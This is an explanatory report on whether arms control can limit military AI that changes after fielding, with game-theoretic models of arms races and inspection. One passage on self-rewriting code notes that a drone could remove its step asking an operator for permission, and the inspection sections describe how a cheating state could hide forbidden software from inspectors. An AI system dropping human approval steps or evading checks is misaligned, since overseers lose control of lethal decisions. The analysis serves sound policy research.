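# Whether arms control can bind military AI systems that adapt after deployment

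## What it means for a weapon to adapt, and what arms control requires

Arms control is the practice by which states agree to limit the development, production, deployment or use of weapons. Its best-known treaties cover nuclear missiles, chemical weapons and landmines, which change little after they are made. But engineers can replace military software after a weapon reaches the troops, and some of it can change during use without human intervention. This report is about whether states could agree on a binding limit for such weapons, verify compliance and abide by it.

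Governments already discuss a related problem, autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that works by consensus. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention in those tasks, but it need not adapt. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, behaves the same way on every flight. A system can also adapt without being autonomous, as when a recognition program that only advises a human gunner changes every week. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing rules suit older, non-adaptive machines and offer little on systems whose behaviour changes after fielding.

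### Five ways a fielded weapon can change

A target-recognition model is in effect a very long formula. It takes in the pixels of a camera image and returns labels with scores, such as 0.93 for "tank" and 0.05 for "truck". The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters. The smallest drone models have tens of thousands of them, and large language models have billions. During training, a program shows the model labelled pictures, measures how far its answers are from the labels, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, engineers copy the final parameters onto the drone, which applies the formula without changing them. Because no one writes a rule for what a tank looks like, the file doesn't contain one that a person could read.

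Suppose a small attack drone carries such a model. Before launch, its operators set mission parameters, which are limits such as target types, area, duration and number of engagements, and are separate from the model's parameters. They allow the drone to strike one tank, inside a marked area, within the hour. Then the enemy drapes its tanks in old tyres and the model stops recognising them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* recounts how military lawyers and engineers worked through this scenario at a symposium in May 2025. Adaptation after deployment means a change in a fielded system's behaviour that comes from altered software, parameters or stored memory. The drone has not adapted in this sense, because its model's parameters are the same and only the tanks' appearance has changed. Its owners could make it adapt in five ways.

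The most familiar kind of adaptation is an update, in which people change the software and send it to fielded systems. Engineers gather pictures of tanks covered with tyres, label them, retrain the model, test it and transmit a new file. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) covers a Navy programme that teaches underwater drones to recognise unfamiliar mines, and reports the contractor, Domino Data Lab, as saying that an update once took up to six months and now takes days. Verdict reported much the same figures from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Both accounts come from parties with a stake in the same programme, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence. An update leaves good records: a numbered version, the training pictures, test results and the old file for comparison. It may also leave a legal file, because US Army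 rules require a new legal review when soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or expected effects. Such a change is a material modification, meaning one large enough to need a new test or review. The symposium left open whether retraining on tyre-covered tanks counts as a material modification.

Retraining a model on data that a whole fleet gathers can look like an ordinary update with better images. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian companies retraining small models on data from their own battlefield operations. In federated learning, which *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* (2025) surveys among other methods for drones, the images stay on the aircraft. Each drone trains its own copy of the model and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central point, which merges them and returns a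 common model. Ten drones that have each seen a few disguised tanks can pool what they learned this way. This is still an update if an engineer checks the merged model before the drones load it, but without that check, people are no longer part of the process. The changes are also harder to trace, because the merged file sits in one place while the images that shaped it remain scattered over ten aircraft, some of which will not return.

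A third route is to give the drone a memory and leave its parameters unchanged. Suppose an operator tells the drone that a shape it has seen under some tyres is a tank. The drone stores the image with a note, then retrieves the note and acts on it when it next sees something similar. *Memento-Skills* (2026) gives the commercial reason for this design: constant retraining is too expensive, so most agents built on language models (programs that act through tools as well as answering) are deployed with frozen parameters.

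Memory can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave a frozen language model 97 simulated bank-customer tasks, four times each, and let it write rules for itself after every attempt. When the model was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without memory. When it was also given the correct solution after a failure, its success rate was 2.6 times the no-memory rate. The authors work for the company that makes the memory system, the feedback contained no errors and the same tasks kept coming back, so the gains would probably be smaller for a drone facing an inventive enemy. When two models each read the finished memory the other had built, one improved by 22 percentage points and the other by 7. This result matters as much for arms control, because it means learned behaviour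 can be copied between machines as a text file.

Robots can do something similar. *Dejavu* (2025) describes a robot controller that corrects its movements by consulting a growing bank of its own successful runs, again with frozen parameters. An inspector who compared the parameter files from before and after the bank grew would find them identical, even though the robot acts differently.

The memory itself is much easier to read. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) contrasts its visible, editable units with knowledge held inside a model's parameters. *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms* (Iannoli, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated search-and-rescue swarm of ten drones in which every note had an identifier, a time and the name of the drone that made it, and could affect the next decision. These notes are close to an ideal audit record,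 but the drones delete the oldest ones whenever the memory fills up, so an inspector who arrives late finds only recent notes.

On-board learning includes both writing such notes without human approval and the fourth route, in which the drone retrains its own parameters in use. Such retraining can run on tiny hardware. In *On-Device Federated Continual Learning*, Kröger, Cioflan and colleagues (2025) used the chip of a 27-gram drone to train only the last layers of a network of about 30,000 parameters to recognise faces. One pass over 28 pictures took 178 milliseconds, and a full round in which three drones trained and merged their results took 10.5 seconds, nearly all of it radio transmission.

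The network began with 65% accuracy on four faces, and its accuracy was 46% after it learned six more in two sessions. A network that saw all ten faces at once reached 56%, and one that trained on the new faces with no safeguard fell to 22%. Engineers call it catastrophic forgetting when new training overwrites old knowledge. Keeping a few old images and training on them again helps. Nae, Barbu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning on the Fly*, taught a drone's object detector five classes one after another while retaining 5% of the earlier images. It scored about 83 out of 100 when they kept the images it was forgetting fastest, against 61 when they chose at random. The footage was controlled and mostly indoor, and they timed the detector running on small computers, but not its training. The same problem applies to the attack drone. Teaching it about tyres may make it worse at telling a tank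 from a fire engine, and nobody will have asked for that change or tested it.

On-board training also leaves the trace that is hardest to interpret of the five. Someone who kept a copy of the old file can see that the parameters have changed and can restore the old ones, but it is harder to tell what the new ones encode. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that a fact cannot be deleted from a set of parameters the way a row can be deleted from a database, and that no good method exists for tracing a behaviour to the update that caused it. Because each drone ends up with its own parameters, examining one reveals less about the others.

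The last kind of adaptation is software rewriting its own code. The drone might write a routine that looks for tracks and a gun barrel whenever tyres hide the hull, and use it from then on. The evidence comes from coding agents, which are language-model programs that write and test software. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes some that build new tools during a job and one that modifies its own control logic. It represents an agent's configuration at step *t* as A(t) = (S(t), H(t), θ(t)), where S is stored material such as memory and tools, H is the code that organises the work, and θ is the parameters. The agent uses experience to generate a changed configuration, which it then adopts or discards. Changes in H or θ tend to affect more decisions than changes in S, and are harder to trace or reverse.

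Rewritten code is at least text, so a programmer can compare two versions line by line if the machine has kept both. But a drone that can rewrite its code to add a check for gun barrels could also remove the step that asks an operator for permission. This is probably the most speculative way for weapons to adapt, because coding agents learn from quick test results that a drone over a battlefield mostly doesn't get. From here on, "self-modifying system" means one that changes its own parameters, memory or code. On-board learning is the most common form.

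Under most of these routes, the mission parameters do not change. They still permit "tanks", but the drone now treats a different set of objects as tanks. A treaty drafter has to decide whether it is still the same weapon.

### What an arms control agreement contains

An agreement that binds rivals has to define what it covers, ban or cap it, provide some way to verify compliance, and include a plan for responding to violations.

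The first problem in controlling digital weapons is defining them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reviewed past attempts at arms control in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) and concluded that agreements need simple, clear lines. The ban on lasers that blind permanently has held up well, partly because it still allows armies to use lasers that dazzle temporarily. In *Modernizing Arms Control* (2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues ask what would count as an "arm" in software, and whether rules should cover objects or behaviour. For the drone, a rule might cover the airframe, the model file, the ability to learn in flight, or the act of striking something outside an approved list. The choice matters because banning on-board learning would still let a state send its drones a new model every morning,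 and the enemy might not notice the difference.

Arms control can restrict a weapon at several stages. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty tries to keep states from acquiring the technology, and the landmine convention forbids producing and stockpiling the weapon. Other treaties cap the number of weapons or regulate only their use in war. A ban on possession is much easier to verify than a ban on use, because a stored weapon is already a violation and inspectors can look for it in peacetime, whereas a ban on use is violated in combat, where inspectors rarely go. If only use were banned, a state could equip every drone with learning software for exercises and promise to switch it off in battle.

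A binding limit is a legal obligation on states, usually in a treaty. Political declarations and guidelines are voluntary, including the 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons that CCW members endorsed in 2019. Most confidence-building measures are also voluntary. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) distinguishes these measures from arms control because they work through openness and cooperation and set no agreed ceiling. Persi Paoli and colleagues thought voluntary tools were more likely to succeed for military AI in the short term, but granted that they may be hard to verify and enforce. However, CNAS counts cases in which enemies held back through tacit understanding, with no written agreement, and binding treaties can expire, as New START, which capped US and Russian nuclear warheads, did in February 2026.

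Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its obligations. Rivals need it because each has a motive to cheat, as the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, 2022) says of arms control in general. Past treaties could often rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Trained experts on both sides could accept such a reading. No instrument yet gives a comparable reading of what a neural network will do.

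Software also makes worse an old problem called the transparency-security trade-off, in which an inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal secrets the rival can exploit. If a state hands over its drone's model file, the rival can test disguises on a laptop until it finds one that works, such as the tyres.

The law of treaties lets states suspend or end an agreement after another party's material breach, and CNAS argues that in wartime fear of reprisal restrains armies far more than fear of disapproval. Either response must come within the breakout time, *B*, which is the period a state needs to go from compliance to a militarily useful violation. If the other states need time *D* to detect the violation and *R* to respond, the limit protects those who comply only when *D* + *R* is less than *B*. *B* may be years for a weapon that needs new factories, but it could be very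 short for a drone whose airframe is legal but whose learning is not. Using the nano-drones' 10.5 seconds as an estimate of *B* would exaggerate the danger, since three toy-sized aircraft recognising faces have no military use, and a real violation needs a tested model and a fleet to put it on. But a state that had already done its testing secretly in a laboratory would need only the time it takes to copy a file to the fleet, so inspections every three months would come too late. Limiting the number of airframes would lengthen *B* again, but it would also restrict many drones that never learn anything.

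A limit on adaptation raises three questions. The first is whether states would accept it. CNAS regards a weapon's military value as the biggest influence on whether states want a limit, and adaptation has military value because tyres can defeat a drone that cannot adjust to them. The second is whether others could check compliance, since the change may be in a memory file, a few thousand numbers or a routine the machine wrote an hour ago. The third is whether the parties would keep to the limit in war. In the early twentieth century, states agreed to restrain their submarines and at first did so, but they stopped when they found during the war how hard the rules were to follow.

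## Models of why a state that expects an advantage refuses a limit

Whether a state would accept a limit on weapons that adapt depends partly on what it expects to happen without one. Game theorists study such choices by giving each side a payoff for every combination of actions and working out which combinations would last. Most of the relevant models concern nuclear weapons, war or advanced AI in general, so their reasoning applies to weapons that adapt but their numbers don't.

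### Why enemies have something to bargain over

Arms control between enemies makes sense only if one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin built *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) on this idea. In a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they write that rivals share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. In an essay reprinted in *Dædalus*, Schelling (2005) made the same point about the Soviet Union, arguing that both countries can suffer losses and so both can gain by cooperating to avoid them. The savings alone could be large. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put military spending at about 2.2% of world output in 2016. They find arming as puzzling as war, because rivals could reach the same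 outcome by negotiating, without paying for the weapons.

States that share an interest in a limit may still fail to agree on one. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. This security dilemma can push two states into an arms race even if neither wants anything the other has. One of his examples is a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared Britain building a line alone, Russia building one alone, and both building. It concluded that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but that this was still much better than letting Russia build alone. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

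### A game with four outcomes

Suppose two states, A and B, decide every year whether to field drones with on-board learning or keep their drones' software fixed. In the even race, both are equally good at building drones that learn, while in the lopsided race, A expects to come out ahead. The payoffs below are invented scores.

| What happens that year | Even race: A | Even race: B | Lopsided race: A | Lopsided race: B |
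|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both field | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Only A fields | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Only B fields | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Whatever its rival does, a state in the even race does better by fielding. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival fields too. If the states choose only once, both field and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

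Repetition can change the result. Suppose each state refrains from fielding the system as long as the other does, and fields it permanently after a violation. Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year, so that δ = 0.5 means next year counts half as much. A state that complies gets 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1−δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1−δ). Complying is at least as good when δ ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5. Fear of retaliation alone can therefore sustain a limit between equals, provided that neither government is very short-sighted and each finds out within the year what the other did.

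There is some evidence that armies behave this way. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. Morrow found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that restraint by one side alone was rare.

The lone restrainer's payoff of 0 doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters once a state doubts its rival. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. Suppose δ is 0.8, and A thinks B will either keep its word as long as A does or field from the start. If B fields, A loses only 1 by restraining for a year, because it gets 0 instead of 1. Restraint is then worth trying if A puts the chance that B is honest above about 14%. But if A would lose a province during a year of one-sided restraint,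 making the payoff −10, it has to be about 65% sure that B is honest.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes an extreme case, in which two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings can't keep the peace between them, because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead and unable to retaliate. An army whose drones go one season without learning about tyre-covered tanks can still retaliate, so the ordinary repeated game is probably the better model for most adaptive weapons. States can also lower the stakes by agreeing in small steps, as Jervis suggests. For example, freezing the software of one type of drone for one year would risk little and would show each side how the other behaves.

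### When one side expects to win

In the lopsided race, A gets 4 if both field and 3 if both restrain. If B retaliates against A's fielding by fielding too, A still does better than under mutual restraint. A can guarantee itself at least 4 every year by fielding, whatever B does, so no threat B can make within this game will hold A to a limit worth 3, however patient A's government is.

Sceptics of arms control have long said something similar. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, mocks the idea that opponents with hostile designs will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. In the model, state A refuses a limit even without hostile designs, because it expects to be ahead. That would be as true of the United States as of its opponents.

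But the race is wasteful, because it yields 4.5 for the two states together, while restraint yields 6. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman argue that a state's belief in its own superiority isn't enough to prevent a deal, since even a state that expects to win should prefer to get the benefits of winning without the waste of a race. B could compensate A for restraining itself.

Suppose B transfers 1.5 to A each year, but only after both have complied. A then gets 4.5 and B gets 1.5, so both do better than in the race. If A cheats, it gets 5 once and 4 a year after that, so it complies when δ is at least 0.5. B is more tempted to cheat. If it fielded alone, it would get 5 and make no payment, then get 0.5 a year, so it complies only when δ is at least 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. With a smaller payment of about 1.27, both would need a δ of about 0.73. A bargain therefore exists, but it requires more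 patience than one between equals, for which a δ of 0.5 was enough.

The terms of a treaty could compensate A in place of money. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, notes that states negotiate to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or to stabilise a rivalry, and that governments have usually pursued several of these aims at once. If A's engineers are faster at sending out updates and B is catching up in on-board learning, a treaty that bans only on-board learning gives A part of its 1.5 without an explicit payment. B would still sign if the alternative was bad enough.

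A bargain of this kind has to last for years, during which the balance of power may shift. Fearon showed how this can lead to war between states that understand each other perfectly. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 70% chance from next year. War costs the declining state 2.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect to win 70% of the prize permanently, which is worth 7, or 5 after the cost of the war. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole prize this year. From next year, the rising state will leave it only what it could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 a year. Waiting is therefore worth 1.9, so the declining state attacks. Yet both would have preferred a permanent split that gave the declining state 60%. The declining state would have got 6 instead of 5, and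 the rising state 4 instead of 3 minus its own war costs. The split fails because the rising state cannot bind itself to keep giving its rival 60% once it is strong enough to take more.

In a commitment problem, both sides would prefer a deal to a fight, but one of them will later have a reason to break the deal and no authority can enforce it. In a model with one rising and one declining state, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1−δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight states give the next period relative to the present one. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of conflict, including preventive war and pre-emptive attack, to large and rapid shifts in power.

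A may stop honouring an arms limit if its lead grows until B's payment no longer makes up for giving that lead up. B, knowing this, may not want to pay for a promise that will lapse when it matters most. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine payments in the other direction, from a leader to a laggard that agrees to stay out of a race. The leader can't credibly promise to keep paying, but it can share other technology, which leaves the laggard able to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal. Their model is civilian nuclear help under the non-proliferation treaty. When the rewards for being first are high, however, the trade works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. An army would also have to find something worth sharing that doesn't improve its rival's targeting, which looks harder with software than with nuclear power stations.

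### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

A refuses the limit because it knows that it has the advantage. Suppose instead that neither state knows which of them will win the race, and that the winner gets 4 a year and the loser 0.5. A state that gives itself a probability *p* of winning expects 0.5 + 3.5*p* a year from the race, which is less than the 3 it gets under the limit as long as *p* is below about 0.71. At even odds it expects only 2.25 from the race, so both states should want the limit, and neither has to pay the other to accept it.

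This is the case for negotiating early. Lamberth and Scharre add that armies may give up a weapon more easily before they depend on it for defence. They also note that uncertainty can discourage early limits, because a government that doesn't know what a technology will be good for may prefer to keep its options open. The opportunity may also be short, since AI advances quickly and, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, negotiations take so long that the technology may have changed before they finish.

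Optimism can also prevent an early agreement. In Fearon's simplest example, two states can either divide $100 or fight over it at a cost of $20 each. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Similarly, if A and B each put their own chances of winning the weapons race at 75%, each expects about 3.1 from the race and turns down the 3 it would get from restraint, although their actual chances can't add up to 150%. When the two estimates add up to less, a payment can make restraint acceptable to both. If A's estimate is 80% and B's is 50%, any transfer from B to A between 0.3 and 0.75 is enough. Once the estimates add up to more than about 143%, no transfer works.

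They could in principle share what they know and agree on the odds. Fearon explains why states often don't, using the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Japan had good intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved, while Russian leaders assumed that Japan wouldn't dare to attack. Announcing that its army was good would not have convinced Russia, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. A state whose drones can recognise targets despite tyre covers faces much the same problem, because a demonstration would prompt the enemy to look for another disguise.

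A state may also want to leave a treaty once it learns that it is ahead, and better information would make this more likely. Suppose the two states sign at even odds, and three years later A learns that it would win with a probability of 95%. The race is now worth about 3.8 to A, so it wants to leave. An early treaty therefore has to deter the parties from leaving or keep them from finding out who is ahead. A ban on fielding might make it harder to find out, because combat is the real test of a weapon that adapts to an enemy. But states could still learn a good deal from laboratory trials and from watching other states' wars.

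Political uncertainty may matter as well as technological uncertainty. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. If so, the best time for a treaty may depend little on the state of the software.

### What adaptation adds

The argument so far would also apply to a limit on tanks or submarines. But a state's lead in a weapon that adapts can grow as the weapon is used, and nobody can predict how well a rival's version will perform next year.

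A lead that grows weakens retaliation. In the even race, a state that cheated got 5 for one year and then 1 a year like everyone else. But a year of fielding drones alone could also give it combat data that its rival lacks, such as images to train the next drone, whereas a tank built in secret doesn't help produce more tanks. If this head start makes the race that follows worth 1 + *h* a year to the cheat, each state must give next year a weight of at least 2/(4−*h*) for the limit to hold. That weight is 0.5 without a head start, as before, and 0.67 when *h* is 1. When *h* reaches 2, no amount of patience will sustain the limit, because cheating once leads to a race that is as good as restraint.

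How large *h* would be in practice is unclear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, say that effects may compound in the development of advanced AI, turning a small lead into a much larger one. Ukrainian companies already retrain models on data from their own operations, which is consistent with this. But pictures of last year's disguises lose value when the enemy adopts new ones, and catastrophic forgetting or a stolen memory file could also shrink the lead.

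A leader risks less by pausing than it might think if its rival depends on copying it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that is six months behind the leader in general AI and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close the gap rather than six. The figures are illustrative and describe whole national AI industries, but a drone maker that mostly imitates its enemy would presumably also slow down if that enemy stopped advancing.

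Gan also finds that a deal that suits both sides when they sign it can stop suiting them later, even if nobody cheats. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme could catch up faster and the other side would have less time to respond. In his main example, the agreement is worth keeping for 18.9 months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the incentive to sign may depend on the size of the gap between the two sides. It puts the American lead over China at around seven months for AI models in general. Nobody has published a comparable figure for how fast two armies' drones learn, and a government would have trouble estimating it even for its own drones.

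Adaptation also makes a rival's future performance harder to predict. When a treaty limits missiles, each side can count what it faces. But two drones with the same airframe and software today may behave quite differently after six months of on-board learning in different places. This uncertainty should move an honest estimate of who will win towards even odds, which favours an agreement. However, two general staffs could also look at the same trials and each conclude that its own side is ahead.

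Uncertainty also makes it easier for a state to build up strength unnoticed. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises an argument by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that a state won't attempt a large military build-up if its rivals can fully observe it, because they would deter it. On their account, the dangerous shifts are the ones that others can't see clearly. Retraining a model is hard to see because, unlike a new shipyard, it doesn't show up in satellite pictures.

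*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models the effect of states telling each other more about their capabilities when they are developing a military technology that could cause a disaster harming everyone. Each state has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s*, which slows it down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The probability that state 1 wins is e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a performance lead of 0.5, state 1 wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1, and more than 99% of the time if *m* is 10.

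In the model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and learning about a rival's capability can make a race either safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but cut back on safety in order to win when they discover that they are close. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer unless the race is highly decisive. Most contests between drones and disguises probably aren't highly decisive, since each side keeps countering the other's last move. If so, exchanging some test results before a negotiation would do more good than harm.

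### Reasons a leader might hold back anyway

A might still accept a limit if it fears its own weapons. Suppose accidents reduce A's payoff by an average of *c* a year when both states field these weapons. The race is then worth 4 − *c* to A, and A will keep to a limit without payment if δ is at least 2/(1+*c*). If *c* is 1.5, that threshold is 0.8. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If losing control would be bad enough compared with the value of the prize, each state pauses out of self-interest. A frontrunner that is confident of winning and not very afraid of catastrophe still races. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can win makes a pause easier to sustain.

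Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, treat the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which both sides like mutual restraint best and race only because they fear that the other will. Jervis calls this game a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can share a stag if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. The table above would describe this game only if the payoff for fielding alone dropped from 5 to below 3. Verification would then be enough, because each side would already prefer mutual restraint and need only reassurance that the other would comply. Katzke and Futerman still expect arms control for AI in general to fail, since inspectors can't easily tell military AI from civilian AI or separate it from everything else an army does.

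This fear probably isn't strong enough in the case of an ordinary drone. If the yearly chance of disaster were 15%, A would have to lose 10 in the disaster, twice what it gains from a year of fielding alone, to bring *c* up to 1.5. A drone that learns to mistake fire engines for tanks is terrible for the people near it, but a government at war may count the harm as a small loss, and the victims may be the other side's civilians. The argument looks much stronger for systems whose mistakes could start or widen a war. The state that is behind may also see the risk differently from the leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard avoids a risky technology until it has caught up if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable, but that a capable laggard may take the risk in a bitter rivalry.

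Concern for its reputation could give A another reason not to field learning drones. If A has publicly promised restraint, breaking the promise may make other states trust it less in later negotiations. Patell and Guest, who study whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, see three problems with relying on reputation. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, particularly if their country gains by it. A penalty that looks large today may look small once the state has become far stronger. A later government may also not share the intentions of the government that made the promise. They do think restraint becomes easier when rivals are unsure how much power the technology will bring. That condition fits learning drones better than it fits the extreme case they worry about most.

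B can also link the limit to something else that A values, such as trade, intelligence or access to bases. If A would lose cooperation worth 1.5 a year by fielding, the arithmetic is the same as for accidents, and a δ of 0.8 is enough. But ending that cooperation would usually hurt B as well, so A may not believe that B would do it. Jervis gives this as one reason for the collapse of a nineteenth-century understanding between Britain and France, in which each thought the other needed the relationship too much to break it off. Linkage probably works best when B has several things to offer and can withdraw them one at a time.

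The strength of these replies depends on the real payoffs, which no model can supply. Small changes to the invented payoffs can reverse the result. If restraint were worth 4.2 to A, perhaps because it made an accidental war less likely, A would keep the limit without payment if it was patient enough. If winning the race were worth 5.6, the race would yield more in total than restraint does, and any payment large enough for A to accept would leave B worse off than racing.

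Asking governments what they expect to gain from a limit won't reliably establish their payoffs. A state that hopes to be compensated for its restraint has a reason to exaggerate its lead, and one that fears losing has a reason to exaggerate the dangers. The models also treat each state as a single player, but an air force, a drone manufacturer and a finance ministry may each want something different from the same limit, so it isn't obvious whose payoffs to ask about.

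## Models and experiments on inspection and cheating

The threat of retaliation held the two rivals to a limit only because each found out within a year what the other had done. Real governments have to gather evidence of what their rivals are doing, and a state that cheats will try to hide it. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) models this as an inspection game, in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps a legal obligation that it may gain by breaking. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned early studies of such games in the 1960s.

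### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a state gains *g* from an undetected violation, loses *L* from a detected one, and gets 0 from complying. If inspectors detect a violation with probability *p*, the average payoff from cheating is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. The state does better by complying when this payoff is below zero, which is when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition in terms of the probability that a violation goes undetected.

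If *g* is 2, which is what a state gained from a year of cheating in the even race, and *L* is 6, or about three years of the lower payoff that followed, the threshold is 2/8, or 25%. Inspectors can then miss almost three violations in four and still deter cheating. The threshold is higher if other states respond weakly. If *L* is only 1, inspectors need a 67% chance of detection, and if no state responds at all, a cheating state loses nothing even when it is certain to be caught.

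Avenhaus also applies the game to ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. A passenger should buy a ticket once the chance of a check exceeds the fare divided by the fine, and the city's figures came close to this. Yet in 1997 its treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before any checks began. Checks that a cheat can foresee therefore don't count towards *p*.

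Inspectors may also accuse a state that has complied. A drone with a dirty lens could behave differently than it did in last month's test even though its software is the same. If an inspection of a compliant state raises a false alarm with probability α, and each alarm reduces that state's payoff by *F*, the threshold rises to (*g* + α*F*)/(*g* + *L*). If α is one in five and *F* is 3, the threshold rises from 25% to 32.5%. False alarms also harm the inspector, so an inspector who expects compliance is tempted not to inspect, and the state is then tempted to cheat. In Avenhaus's solution, the inspector publicly commits in advance to inspecting and to a level of sensitivity high enough to make cheating unprofitable.

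### Visiting a machine that can change back

Suppose a treaty bans on-board learning and a state runs the forbidden version of its drone software 10% of the time. An inspector who finds that version running recognises it 80% of the time. One surprise visit therefore has a 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, chance of catching the state. If the visits are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* visits catches it is 1 − 0.92ⁿ. This is 22% for three visits and 28% for four, so four visits are enough to pass the 25% threshold.

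Better instruments would cut the number of visits only from four to three, even if the inspector never failed to recognise the forbidden version. The state can also run that version less often. If it does so only 2% of the time and the violation is still worth as much to it, the inspector needs 18 visits. If the violation's value shrinks in proportion, the threshold falls to about 6% and five visits are enough. Learning drones are probably closer to the case that needs 18, because a state that cheats in peacetime wants a tested version ready for war, and a few hours of trials a month may be enough to get one.

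It is also doubtful that the visits are independent. Repeating a visit helps if the inspector's tool fails at random. But if the tool always misses certain versions, a state with a copy of it can try versions until one passes, and more visits with the same tool won't detect that version.

These calculations assume that inspections are a surprise. If inspectors announce themselves a few hours ahead and the state can restore the lawful version before they arrive, the chance of detection is zero however many visits they make. If careless operators fail to restore it one time in ten, the chance rises to 0.8% per visit, and 36 visits are needed.

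A state that can count visits can also cheat after the last one. Suppose the treaty allows one visit in two months, and a visit catches only a violation that is under way, as might be the case with software that leaves no record. If the inspector comes in the first month, the state can cheat safely in the second. If not, the state knows that the visit is still to come, and complies. The inspector should come in the first month with a probability *q* that gives the state the same expected gain from cheating at once as from waiting, so that (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* = *qg*. With the same payoffs as before, *q* is 20%. The state still expects to gain 0.4 by waiting, because the inspector may use up the visit in the first month.

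Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves this problem for any number of periods, visits and violations. With four visits in twelve months, the formula gives a 21% chance of a visit in the first month. An even spread would give 33%, but the inspector has to save visits for later. A state planning one violation expects to gain about 0.3 from it, compared with 2 if nobody inspected. Von Stengel also finds that if the inspector commits to the random schedule in advance, the state complies as long as visits remain. A treaty on software should therefore avoid a fixed annual number of visits that can run out before the year ends.

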